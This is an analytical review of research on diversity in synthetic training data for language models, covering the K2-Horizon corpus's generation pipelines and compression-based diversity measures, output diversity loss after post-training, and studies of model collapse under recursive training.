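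Niklaus and colleagues write that the benefit of varied prompts ends at about 20 billion tokens. But they used only that token budget, and finding such a limit takes experiments with several budgets. Hugging Face more cautiously suggests that variety may begin to help at larger scales. DatologyAI's claim concerns trillions of tokens, so the two studies don't contradict each other. At 20 billion tokens, a developer seems to lose nothing by using only the best format.

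### Predicting which dataset will work

Training a student on every candidate dataset takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also checked whether scores that need less compute could predict the results. They tested two classifiers that developers use to select web pages, one that scores educational value and one from the DCLM project. The rank correlations cover 83 of the 90 experiments because the other seven had faulty scores.

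| Score | Correlation with the students' average score |
| --- | --- |
| DCLM score of the rephrased text | 0.56 |
| Increase in DCLM score through rephrasing | 0.61 |
| Educational score of the original pages | 0.27 |
| Educational score of the rephrased text | −0.08 |

The educational classifier is misleading here because it gives lower scores to tables, FAQs and mathematical notation, the formats that worked best. The length of the rephrased text relative to the original page had no meaningful relationship with performance either.

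For diversity, Niklaus and colleagues report a correlation of −0.29 with student performance, based on the Vendi score of the texts' embeddings. They interpret it as showing that student models do worse when the formatting is more rigid. The correlation is weak, and its direction is unclear. The Vendi score rises with diversity, so if −0.29 is the correlation with the score itself, models trained on more varied datasets did worse. The paper doesn't explain why it treats a score for variety in meaning as a measure of rigid formatting.

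Even with the favorable reading, the connection is much weaker than the correlation of about 0.9 that Jung and colleagues found between G-Vendi, their gradient-based measure, and performance on reasoning tasks. Unlike their experiments, the rephrasing experiments changed the generator, the format and the source pages, each of which can change a student's score without changing how varied the data is.

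## Ten trillion synthetic tokens: K2-Horizon

Hugging Face's rephrasing experiments trained student models on about 20 billion tokens and left open whether variety matters more at larger scales. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a pretraining corpus about a thousand times as large. The corpus has 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them synthetic, and the team trained four of its six models on it. The team warns that synthetic data at this scale easily collapses into a few repetitive patterns, and calls diversity "the main constraint in our data design".

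The same team had used much less synthetic text for its previous model. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a pretraining run of around 12 trillion tokens in which the team deliberately limited synthetic data. The training data included roughly 950 billion words of questions and answers based on existing documents.

Language models probably wrote more than half of the new corpus, or more than 10 trillion tokens. In the earlier mix that the team developed into the final one, the team's categories of mostly synthetic text make up 45%, or 9.9 trillion of 22 trillion tokens. The "web" category also contains synthetic text because it includes Nvidia's Nemotron-CC data. About three-quarters of the tokens the team took from that dataset are rephrased pages, translations and generated questions.

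### 66 billion ways to ask for a programming task

The K2 Team had no large collection of programming problems to start from, so they had a model write them, with three seeds in every prompt:

- **A concept:** one of 1,304 standard algorithms and data structures, in fields such as graphs and text processing.
- **A code snippet:** 20 to 30 lines of real Python code, as inspiration for the setting and style.
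- **Diversity knobs:** randomly chosen values for independent attributes of the task. They include its difficulty, how precisely the prompt specifies it, one of 90 application domains, and 12 yes-or-no switches for features such as starter code.

The knobs have 50.3 million possible settings. With 1,304 concepts, that makes 66 billion combinations, before counting the snippets. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, made five passes over 57 million Python files, writing one task per file on each pass. After the team removed truncated and overlong results, 259 million tasks remained.

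The figure of 66 billion overstates the variety, because most combinations differ only in presentation. The 12 switches alone multiply the number of settings by 4,096.

| Seeds counted | Combinations |
| --- | --- |
| Concepts and all knobs | 66 billion |
| Concepts and all knobs except the 12 switches | 16 million |
| Concepts and application domains only | 117,360 |

The last row comes closest to a count of subjects. If the 259 million tasks were spread evenly, each pair of concept and domain would have about 2,200. In three of the five passes, the team also used a restricted set of knobs and phrased every task as a vague user request. Much of the remaining variety has to come from the code snippets.

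Different prompts don't guarantee different tasks, since a generator may ignore some of the settings. GPT-4o-mini, for example, followed the topic seeds in SimpleStories much more reliably than the style seeds. As evidence that the tasks do differ, the team reports that two tasks on the same concept share only 1% of their 5-grams on average. But each concept has around 199,000 tasks, so even if every task had a hundred exact copies, the average would rise by only about 0.05 percentage points. Tasks with no 5-grams in common may also need the same algorithm, just as math problems with different stories can use the same equation.

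The knobs vary the tasks, but the solutions are much longer, with a median of 8,600 tokens. GPT-OSS-120B wrote all of these too, and the pretraining data includes its step-by-step reasoning. For math, where the solutions come from GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B, the team acknowledges that such reasoning "lacks diversity and can often appear unnatural". They had GPT-OSS rewrite Qwen3's solutions as study guides and as five kinds of dialogue, including debates and interviews. The rewrites contain about 2.1 trillion tokens, and the original solutions contain 1.2 trillion.

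### Texts based on search results

Another 3.18 trillion tokens combine information from several web pages, whereas a rephrased text draws on only one. The K2 Team produced them in four steps:

1. Build a searchable index of 994 million documents, mostly web pages, divided into 4 billion short passages.
2. Collect questions from Quora and from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches, and have a model write five deeper follow-up questions for each. This gave about 6 million questions.
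3. Retrieve eight whole documents for each question.
4. Have GPT-OSS-120B use them to write a text in a given form. It might be one of 58 genres, such as a legal memorandum or a lesson plan, or follow one of 47 modes of reasoning, such as counterfactual or game-theoretic reasoning. Other prompts ask for plans or data-science projects.

In one variant, the prompt also sets three of 22 attributes, such as mood, audience and narrative structure. The same document can then lead to a speculative text for children or a formal first-person text for experts.

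The number of questions limits coverage far more than the size of the index does. Six million questions with eight documents each can reach at most 48 million documents, less than 5% of the index, and fewer if related questions lead to the same pages. The pipeline produced 1.1 billion texts, or more than 180 per question. The reasoning group alone contains 502 million texts, but 6 million questions and 47 modes make only 282 million pairs. Some pairs must therefore have occurred more than once, unless the variant with extra attributes accounts for the surplus.

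Many of the texts thus rely on the same eight documents. They can still differ in content, because a game-theoretic analysis of a trade dispute will use different facts from a counterfactual one. Chen and colleagues used a similar approach successfully, writing about the same topics in several styles and for several readers. Their gain came from four styles, though, and nobody has tested whether a model still benefits from the hundredth text on a question.

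### Layouts and a folder called /workspace

The team also reused 32.2 million conversations from earlier fine-tuning data as pretraining text. A single template for all of them would have become one of the most repeated patterns in the corpus, so a program chose a layout for each conversation. For 43% of them, it combined one of 21 sets of turn labels, such as "User:" and "Assistant:", with one of 7 separators and one of 7 ways to frame the conversation, allowing 1,029 layouts. It turned the rest into other formats, such as interviews, screenplays and documents with sections.

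These layouts add no new subjects, but they are more reliable than style instructions in a prompt because a program always applies the chosen layout.

A mistake in a later training stage shows what can happen without such variation. The team trained their models on 2.3 million recorded sessions in which a coding agent, a model that edits and runs code by itself, worked on a software project. They had varied the tasks carefully, but the project was always in a folder called /workspace. When a project was somewhere else, the trained model kept looking for /workspace. Tasks that didn't state the location took twice as many commands, and the pass rate fell by 40%. The team then varied the folder and added a step in which the agent checks where it is.

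This is the most direct evidence so far that students learn repeated patterns as rules. The wrong behavior matches one exact string in the training data, and a shortage of subjects can't explain it. It also shows a weakness of knobs, which vary only what their designers think to vary.

### WZIP: finding repetition across many documents

To measure diversity, the K2 Team compressed large numbers of documents together. Gzip is unsuitable for this because it only looks for repetition within the previous 32 kilobytes. The search-based texts average about 2,800 tokens, so gzip would compare each text with only the previous two or three.

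Looking further back requires longer pointers, because each pointer has to encode the distance to the earlier occurrence. Choosing one of 32,768 positions takes 15 bits, while choosing one of a billion takes 30. Three ordinary letters take about 15 bits to write out, so replacing them with a 30-bit pointer would waste space, but replacing a 60-letter sentence with the same pointer saves a lot.

The team's own compressor, WZIP, therefore searches for short repetitions only nearby and for long ones much further back. It finds distant candidates quickly by looking up longer strings, which have fewer accidental matches.

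The compression ratio also has to be measured at several sample sizes. Suppose a generator can write only 1,000 different documents and picks one at random each time, while a second source never repeats itself. If repeated documents take up no space and new ones don't compress at all, the ratios are:

| Documents compressed together | Generator with 1,000 documents | Source without repetition |
| --- | --- | --- |
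| 100 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.58 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 1 |

With 100 documents, the two sources look almost the same. The difference appears as the sample grows, because more of the new documents already have a copy in the sample.

The team plotted such curves for the texts with modes of reasoning, for an earlier version of the pipeline without search or knobs, and for real code and web pages. The ratios for code and web pages start at different levels, but both rise slowly with the number of documents. The final pipeline's curve nearly matches this rise, while the earlier version's output is clearly more repetitive.

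This is good evidence that the changes made the wording more varied, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of search from the effect of the knobs. The plot also covers only 1.3 trillion of the 10 trillion synthetic tokens, and none of the math. Because the team used the compression ratio to guide the pipeline's development, a good final ratio is weaker evidence than a good result on a measure they hadn't used.

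Compression can't detect ideas repeated in different words. If a debate, a lesson plan and a legal memorandum make the same three points from the same eight documents, they still count as varied under WZIP as long as their wording differs. A small sample may also miss copied wording. With 6 million questions, a text in a random sample of 100,000 has less than a 2% chance of sharing its question with another text, so this kind of repetition shows up only in samples of millions.

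The team describes the ratio as a complement to checks of meaning and quality. They had already used existing classifiers to sort their web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. Applying the same classifiers to the synthetic texts would take little extra work and would show how their coverage compares with that of the web pages.

### Repetition that remained

Despite the 66 billion combinations, 73% of the programming tasks ended with "Good luck!", often with a rocket emoji. The K2 Team removed the phrase. Neither of their published measures is suited to finding it, because it is shorter than a 5-gram and makes up a tiny part of the text that WZIP compresses, so someone had to notice it by reading. Subtler repeated patterns from the generator may remain.

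The team also found, in the data for later training stages, that two other generators often mentioned a "desired oververbosity" level in their reasoning, although nobody had given them such an instruction. The phrase occurred in 9.2% of the examples in one snapshot of the synthetic data, and the team now rejects examples that refer to missing instructions.

The team introduced some of the repetition itself. A program added a few questions about the text, such as how often the letter g occurs, to each high-quality web page of more than 300 words. The questions vary, but they come from 11 templates and always follow the same instruction. The high-quality group contains 947 million pages, so this instruction may be one of the most common passages in the corpus.

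The math problems were more repetitive than you'd expect from their number. The team started with about 250 million different problems, but over 80% were procedurally generated by a program that filled in templates. Removing exact duplicates doesn't help, because two questions about whether a number is prime count as different if the numbers differ.

Questions about prime numbers accounted for only 4% of the problems, but for 59% of Qwen3's solutions that exceeded the length limit and 70% of GPT-OSS's. The team had expected the hardest problems to have the longest solutions. Overlong solutions didn't enter the data, so they mostly wasted computing time, but the same pattern reappeared when the team selected hard problems for student-teacher dialogues. Of the 8.1 million problems with long solutions and known answers, 4.5 million were about whether a number was prime, and the team removed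 them.

They think the problems could be much more varied, but report that training on them already worked quite well, judging by the models' math results. If so, a model can learn a good deal of math from a narrow set of problems, at least when the rest of the corpus is broad.

### The case against checking answers

The K2 Team didn't check most of the synthetic pretraining data for correctness. They didn't compare the math solutions with known answers or run the generated programs. They argue that a model learns from every token, so each document contains many small lessons. In a solution that contains "2 + 2 = 5", one token is wrong, but the model can still learn valid notation and techniques from thousands of others. Discarding the whole document would lose those tokens and some diversity. The team removes only defects that spoil many tokens at once, such as endless loops.

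One of their own datasets shows how checking responses can narrow the data. It consists of writing tasks with one to five requirements, such as a word limit, and a program kept only responses that met all of them. Because this favored easy tasks, those with a single requirement made up 41.5% of the prompts but about half of the responses that passed.

One objection is that errors in synthetic data aren't random. Suppose 1,000 solutions contain the same step. If 300 get it wrong in 300 different ways, the right version is still by far the most common, and the student model learns it. But if the generator makes the same mistake in 700 of them, the student learns the mistake. Since one or two generators wrote nearly all the solutions, shared mistakes are likely. A wrong step also affects later steps, because the generator reasons from it.

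The best evidence on this trade-off comes from fine-tuning. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) had a language model write programming problems, solutions and tests. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on solutions selected in different ways, usually with 70,000 synthetic examples per run, and averaged the results over three runs.

Several of their results support the K2 Team's concern about strict filters:

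- Solutions that passed 60% to 80% of their tests generally made better training data than solutions that passed all of them.
- Requiring two passed tests instead of one raised the student's accuracy by 3 points, but requiring more than two lowered it again and removed hard problems in particular.
- Training sets with 40% hard problems gave 6 points higher accuracy than sets with 20%, although the filter was loose in both cases.
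- Human experts found that the tests themselves were unreliable. Of the solutions that failed, 49% passed tests written by junior programmers.

But correctness still mattered, and the findings of Gureja and colleagues favor loosening the filter over removing it. When they kept the problems the same and changed only the solutions, students trained on mostly correct solutions scored 3 points higher than students trained on incorrect ones. They also tried accepting solutions that passed only 10% of their tests, which is close to no filter, but the best results came from stricter settings. With weak tests, even a moderately relaxed filter lowered accuracy.

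Other fine-tuning studies found less benefit from checking. *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs* (2024) reports no significant improvement from keeping only correct answers when the number of examples stayed the same, and suggests lost diversity as one possible reason. *SPARQ* (2025) found fine-tuning robust to invalid reasoning in the data. Errors may matter even less in pretraining, because later stages can correct some of them, but none of these studies tested that.

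A developer can also make more attempts at each problem, so that checking answers doesn't remove most of the hard problems. If the generator solves a problem 20% of the time, a filter that allows one attempt discards it 80% of the time. With eight attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution is 83%. This takes more computing time and requires a reliable test or a known answer, which the K2 Team's generated programming tasks didn't have.

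The team still gives correctness some weight. During the final fine-tuning of its larger models, it trained on all recorded agent sessions, then repeated the correct ones at the end.

### Does diversity beat mixing?

The K2 Team reports that the largest gains came from new and diverse data and that the proportions of the different kinds of data mattered less, which it summarizes as "Diversity beats mixing". Its chapter on pretraining data contains no experiment that isolates diversity, such as training one model on tasks generated with the knobs and another on the same number of tasks generated without them. The comparison with the earlier pipeline measured only how well the text compresses. New data also adds new subjects, more reasoning and more tokens, so its benefit can't be credited to diversity alone.

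A corpus with this much synthetic text can produce strong models. Before post-training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than Qwen3.5-9B-Base on competition math (87.6% against 85.1%) and short Python programs (91.0% against 89.2%). It scored lower on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects (83.3% against 87.4%). A corpus with a lot of generated math and code but less general knowledge could produce this pattern, but the two models differ in too many ways to tell whether it did.

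The other half of the claim, that proportions matter less, is based on a comparison of three candidate mixes of the same sources. The web-heavy mix had 36.8% web text and 4.1% instruction data, the conversations and exercises normally used for fine-tuning. The instruction-heavy mix had 23.0% web text and 13.1% instruction data, and a third mix emphasized math. The table gives the first two mixes' average scores on 13 benchmarks. The first column contains measured scores, and the others contain predictions for models trained on 20 trillion tokens.

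| Mix | 1.5 billion parameters, measured | 3.6 billion, predicted | 7.0 billion, predicted | 31.2 billion, predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web-heavy | 36.6 | 51.8 | 53.6 | 57.4 |
| Instruction-heavy | 40.5 | 49.6 | 51.3 | 55.1 |

The math-heavy mix had the second-highest predicted score for the largest model, 56.7. The team bases its claim on the roughly two-point gap between the best and worst mixes at that size. But it gives no comparable figure for the gain from diverse data, and the measured gap between the small models was almost four points. More extreme mixes might also have differed more.

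The ranking reversed between the measured and predicted scores, and the team chose the web-heavy mix based on the predictions. They explain that math and instruction data improve small models quickly, but the gains soon shrink. Web text covers a far wider range, and a larger model can learn more of it.

The web-heavy mix has a predicted lead of 2.2 points at 3.6 billion parameters and 2.3 points at 31.2 billion. The lead hardly changes while the model becomes almost nine times as large, so the predictions don't show that larger models benefit more from web text. If the reversal is real, the longer training may explain it better than model size. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens has time to learn what it can from instruction data and to keep learning from web pages.

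The prediction method could also have caused the reversal. The team trained 33 small models per mix, measured their errors on several kinds of text, and extended the trends to models 20 times as large and training runs 340 times as long. They then converted the predicted errors into benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier models. If instruction data improves scores by teaching a model how to answer test questions, a formula based mainly on errors in ordinary text could miss part of that benefit.

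The small runs were also too short to show the effect of repetition. At 20 trillion tokens, the instruction-heavy mix would need about 2.6 trillion tokens of instruction data, three to four times what the team had. Earlier work suggests that repeating data this few times does little harm, so repetition would probably change the gap only slightly.

Applying the same method to the 1.5-billion-parameter models would be a simple test. If it wrongly ranked the web-heavy mix first there too, that would mean the method produced the reversal. Results from the large models can't settle the question, because the team trained them only on mixes derived from the web-heavy one.

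## What happens to a model's own output after training on model-written text

The benchmarks in the previous sections mostly measure whether a student's answer is right. They don't measure whether the student would answer differently if it were asked again, so the student's scores can hold steady or rise while its writing becomes more uniform.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew 16 answers to each prompt from 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models, across 15 sets of tasks, and used embeddings to measure how much the answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. In one line of models, supervised fine-tuning on 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two models removed 62% of the pretrained model's diversity. The fully trained model in that line solved 93% of GSM8K's math problems per attempt, compared with 56% for the pretrained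 model, but its 16 answers to a problem were equivalent to only about 1.3 different ones by the Vendi score. A judge also preferred its stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

Some of this loss of diversity is harmless, because wrong answers vary a lot and a better model gives fewer of them. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the decline remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of short programming tasks.

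A second line of models was trained on text from a wider range of generators and had lost only 38% of the original diversity after supervised fine-tuning. This line started from the first line's already narrowed model, so the new data must have restored some variety. The researchers credit the mix of sources, but the new data also contained different tasks and no reasoning steps. After preference tuning and reinforcement learning, the two lines were about equally narrow, retaining 38% and 34% of the original diversity.

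### Six generations of fine-tuning

Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) tracked this narrowing over repeated rounds of training in an early study, *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small model from Meta, on text written by people. The model then wrote a replacement for every training text, and they fine-tuned a fresh copy of OPT-350M on the replacements. They continued this process for six generations on three tasks: summarizing news (which leaves little freedom), completing the abstracts of scientific papers, and writing stories from short prompts.

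The table gives three of their measures as percentages, and higher values mean more varied text. Distinct-3 is the number of distinct three-word sequences divided by the total number of three-word sequences. The syntactic score is the average distance between sentence structures, and the semantic score is the average distance between embeddings.

| Task | Written by | Distinct-3 | Syntactic | Semantic |
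| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News summaries | People | 81.1 | 3.17 | 46.6 |
| | Generation 1 | 68.5 | 1.65 | 47.2 |
| | Generation 6 | 49.2 | 0.82 | 46.6 |
| Abstracts | People | 75.0 | 4.52 | 40.4 |
| | Generation 1 | 48.3 | 3.80 | 39.4 |
| | Generation 6 | 29.5 | 4.10 | 37.1 |
| Stories | People | 70.6 | 4.84 | 43.7 |
| | Generation 1 | 44.2 | 4.23 | 41.4 |
| | Generation 6 | 38.6 | 1.96 | 42.5 |

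Wording became more repetitive in every task, while meaning hardly changed. Some habits also grew stronger over the generations. For example, real abstracts in this field often link to code or data, and after a few generations the models were adding one link after another.

Guo and colleagues conclude that diversity declined fastest in stories, the most open task. Between the first and sixth generations, diversity of sentence structure fell most in stories, though only narrowly, but distinct-3 fell by 13% in stories, compared with 28% in news summaries and 39% in abstracts. The experiment can't isolate the effect of openness because the tasks also differed in sampling temperature (0.3 for news, 0.5 for abstracts and 0.7 for stories).

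The first generation learned only from human text, yet its stories already show more than four-fifths of the total fall in distinct-3. Most of the fall therefore comes from the small model and the way it samples, not from training on synthetic text.

The stable semantic scores don't necessarily contradict Karouzos and colleagues, who found that meaning narrowed while wording stayed as varied or became more so, because the two studies compared different sets of texts. Guo and colleagues compared outputs for many different prompts, which cover different subjects even if a model always handles each subject in the same way. Karouzos and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, so their measure reflects the diversity a developer would get by sending one prompt many times. Guo and colleagues' measure is closer to the diversity from using a new seed for every text.

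### Why rare topics don't come back

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes a process called model collapse, in which the output of each generation of models spoils the training data of the next. In early collapse, a model loses the rare parts of the original distribution. In late collapse, its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

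Early collapse can happen even with a good model. The perfectly even generator from the first section covers about 632 of 1,000 topics in 1,000 texts. If the next model learns the shares in this sample exactly, it gives a topic with two texts a probability of 0.002 and a topic with none a probability of 0. That model then writes another 1,000 texts, the next model learns from those, and so on.

| Generation | Topics left (approx.) |
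| --- | --- |
| 1 | 632 |
| 2 | 469 |
| 3 | 374 |
| 5 | 268 |
| 10 | 158 |

A topic that disappears never returns, because a model never writes about a topic with a probability of 0. Shumailov and colleagues show that such a process always ends with a single item. In this example that would take about 2,000 generations on average, so the early losses matter much more in practice. Larger samples slow the process. With 10,000 texts per generation, about 820 topics would survive ten generations.

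Real models only approximately reproduce the shares in a sample. They can write about some things they never saw in training, but they also make errors, and developers often sample in ways that favor likely text. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M on Wikipedia articles and had each generation continue passages from them, using a search for the most probable continuation, which leaves out rare text from the start. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on human-written test text, and later generations were 20 to 28 points worse. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

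### Adding synthetic data instead of replacing the original

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't throw away their old data when a new model comes out. They pretrained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, had each model write a new dataset of the same size, and then trained the next model from scratch. When they replaced the old stories with the new ones, the error on test stories rose with each generation, but when they added the new stories to the old ones, the error stayed the same or fell.

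Accumulating data also gives later models more text, so the researchers ran a control in which the synthetic data grew just as fast but none of the original data remained. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original data matters apart from the amount of text. The original data, TinyStories, is also synthetic, so the experiment shows the value of keeping a fixed, varied starting set, not human writing in particular.

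They also proved a bound for a much simpler model, linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. With accumulated data, the test error after n generations is

E_n = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise, d is the number of input variables and T is the number of data points added per generation. The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The reason is that the nth generation's data makes up only 1/n of the training set. The errors it introduces shift the result by 1/n as much, which adds 1/n² to the squared error. With replacement, each generation adds the full amount.

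The table gives the error as a multiple of the first generation's error.

| Generation | Replaced by the same amount | Replaced by a growing amount (approx.) | Accumulated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

A bound on the average error doesn't guarantee that rare content survives. In an experiment with generated faces, accumulation preserved major differences such as gender, but details such as glasses seemed to disappear.

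*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It proves, again for a simple linear model, that if a share p of the training data is synthetic and has errors of size c, the test error can't fall below a floor proportional to p²c². Halving the synthetic share cuts this floor to a quarter, but adding more data with the same mix doesn't remove it.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues show that error stays bounded as the number of generations grows, while *Strong Model Collapse* shows that error stops falling as the dataset grows, so the two results are compatible. A position paper, *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), finds eight definitions of model collapse in the literature. It also points out that collapse can be avoided even as synthetic data accumulates and the share of real data falls toward zero.

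Later experiments suggest that accumulation protects variety less well when the amount of training is fixed. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, ran chains of 20 generations. In each generation after the first, they fine-tuned a fresh model of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 4,000 posts drawn from a growing pool of human and generated text. For Twitter posts, quality and semantic diversity hardly changed when a sixteenth of the newly added posts were synthetic. The losses grew as the share rose to an eighth and then a quarter, and leveled off from a half upward. For Wikipedia paragraphs, however, the largest losses came at intermediate shares.

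In their 2023 study, Guo and colleagues added new human stories in every generation, roughly one for every four synthetic ones, but this only slightly slowed the decline in the variety of wording and sentence structure.

### One generator or several

Another possible remedy is to combine text from several generators. In pretraining experiments by Chen and colleagues, models trained on a mixture of text from four generators scored only slightly higher on benchmarks than models trained on text from the best generator alone. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2026) examined how fine-tuning on such a mixture affects a student model's writing.

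They used about 13,500 questions with human-written answers from Dolly and kept 1,500 more for testing. The generators came in three sizes:

| Size | Generators |
| --- | --- |
| Small | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Falcon3-10B |
| Medium | Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral Large, Command R+ |
| Large | Llama-3.1-405B, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 |

For each model size, the Llama model answered all the questions in the single-source dataset, and four models, including Llama, each answered a quarter of them in the multi-source dataset. The third kind of dataset had the original human answers. Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned two students, the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 chat models, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and may change a model less than full fine-tuning. The smaller student learned from the small generators only, and the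 larger one from each size in turn.

The generated answers averaged 243 tokens and the human ones 79. The researchers also modeled vocabulary growth as V(n) = K × n^β, where V(n) is the number of different words in the first n tokens and K and β are fitted constants. The formula gives about 64,000 different words in the first million tokens of the human answers and 43,000 in Llama-3.1-8B's. Part of the gap comes from length, because a million tokens hold nearly 13,000 human answers but only about 4,000 of Llama's, and fewer answers cover fewer subjects.

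These are the results for the smaller student. The lexical scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher when fewer word sequences recur.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | One generator | Four generators | Human answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original Llama's perplexity on the student's answers | 1.30 | 1.26 | 1.38 | 2.68 |
| Student's perplexity on human answers | 8.33 | 11.04 | 6.88 | 4.34 |
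| Lexical diversity within an answer | 75.1 | 73.1 | 75.5 | 76.6 |
| Lexical diversity across answers | 55.1 | 53.7 | 53.0 | 52.1 |
| Semantic diversity | 0.955 | 0.957 | 0.953 | 0.968 |

Schaffelder and Gatt use the perplexity in the first row to measure breadth. Answers from the student trained on one generator's text became more predictable to the original Llama, while those from the student trained on four generators' text became less predictable. But this perplexity measures distance from the original model, so a student that imitated one unfamiliar writer would also score high. The standard deviation of the scores is better evidence of breadth. It was 0.13 with one generator, 0.20 with four and 1.43 with human answers.

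The second row shows a clearer benefit. Training on text from one generator made the student worse at predicting human text, while training on text from four made it better at this than it was before fine-tuning. The 70-billion-parameter student also predicted human text better with four generators than with one, regardless of the generators' size.

Within single answers, the student trained on human text used the most varied wording, and the one trained on a single generator used the least varied. Across different answers, the order of the three fine-tuned students reversed, so the one trained on human text repeated the most wording. These differences are small and may be due to chance, since the scores across answers use only 100 answers per student. The larger student didn't show the reversal. Its wording was more varied with four generators than with one, both within and across answers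 and at all three generator sizes. Larger generators generally made its wording more varied too.

No two students differed significantly in semantic diversity. As in the study by Guo and colleagues, the measure compared answers to different questions, so it would probably miss a student that answers each question in only one way. In a master's thesis on the same experiments, *Exploring the Influence of Synthetic Training Data Diversity* (2025), Schaffelder stresses that different measures of collapse gave different results.

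The experiment also doesn't show that the number of generators made the difference. The single generator was always a Llama model, like the student, while three-quarters of each mixture came from other families. A student trained only on Qwen's answers might have improved as much as one trained on a mixture. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of source diversity from other effects of mixing models with different styles and safety training.

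Using several models instead of one might also help over repeated rounds. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models. In each of ten rounds, the models wrote new text, and the researchers pooled it, shuffled it and divided it again. A single model predicted human text best at first, but groups of four had the lowest average perplexity over all ten rounds. Groups of 16 started badly and then improved. The advantage of several models remained when 10% of the text in each round was original.

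Hodel and West attribute this to models correcting one another's errors. But with 16 models, each one also trained on only a sixteenth of the text per round, so it may have moved away from its pretrained state more slowly. Training a single model on a sixteenth of the text per round would test this.

### What seeds can restore

Within a single round, seeds can prevent much of the loss of diversity, because the generator can still write about topics it seldom chooses. But if a developer trains a student from scratch on an unseeded sample, prompting the student with a topic missing from that sample can't supply the facts. They have to come from documents or from another model that can still produce them. Web pages used as seeds bring in such facts in every round, as long as their contents don't come from the same narrowed models.

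Most of the experiments on repeated training don't test this kind of loss. Guo, Shang and colleagues started every generation from a model pretrained on ordinary text, as did Kovač and colleagues. Later generations produced a narrower range of text, but the underlying models may still have contained the content missing from their output. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained each generation from scratch, so their models could lose content entirely.

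Filtering can't bring back lost content either, although the choice of filter affects what survives. In the 2023 study, removing the 20% of stories that a classifier rated least grammatical made variety decline faster, probably because the classifier favored common phrasing. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested filters on two 7-billion-parameter models over ten generations. They scored the texts on whether sentences with similar meanings also had similar structures. Without a filter, the score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping a random 70% of the texts didn't prevent the fall, but keeping the 70% that worked best for question answering, summarization and a check for contradictions did. The score measures how systematic the language is rather than how varied, so a high score doesn't mean that rare expressions survived.

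Adding new human text may restore variety only in model output of the same kind. When Kovač and colleagues trained models on a mixture of text from several websites, the properties of the human data from one site had little influence on what the models wrote in the style of another. If so, adding encyclopedia articles would do little to restore variety in generated forum posts.
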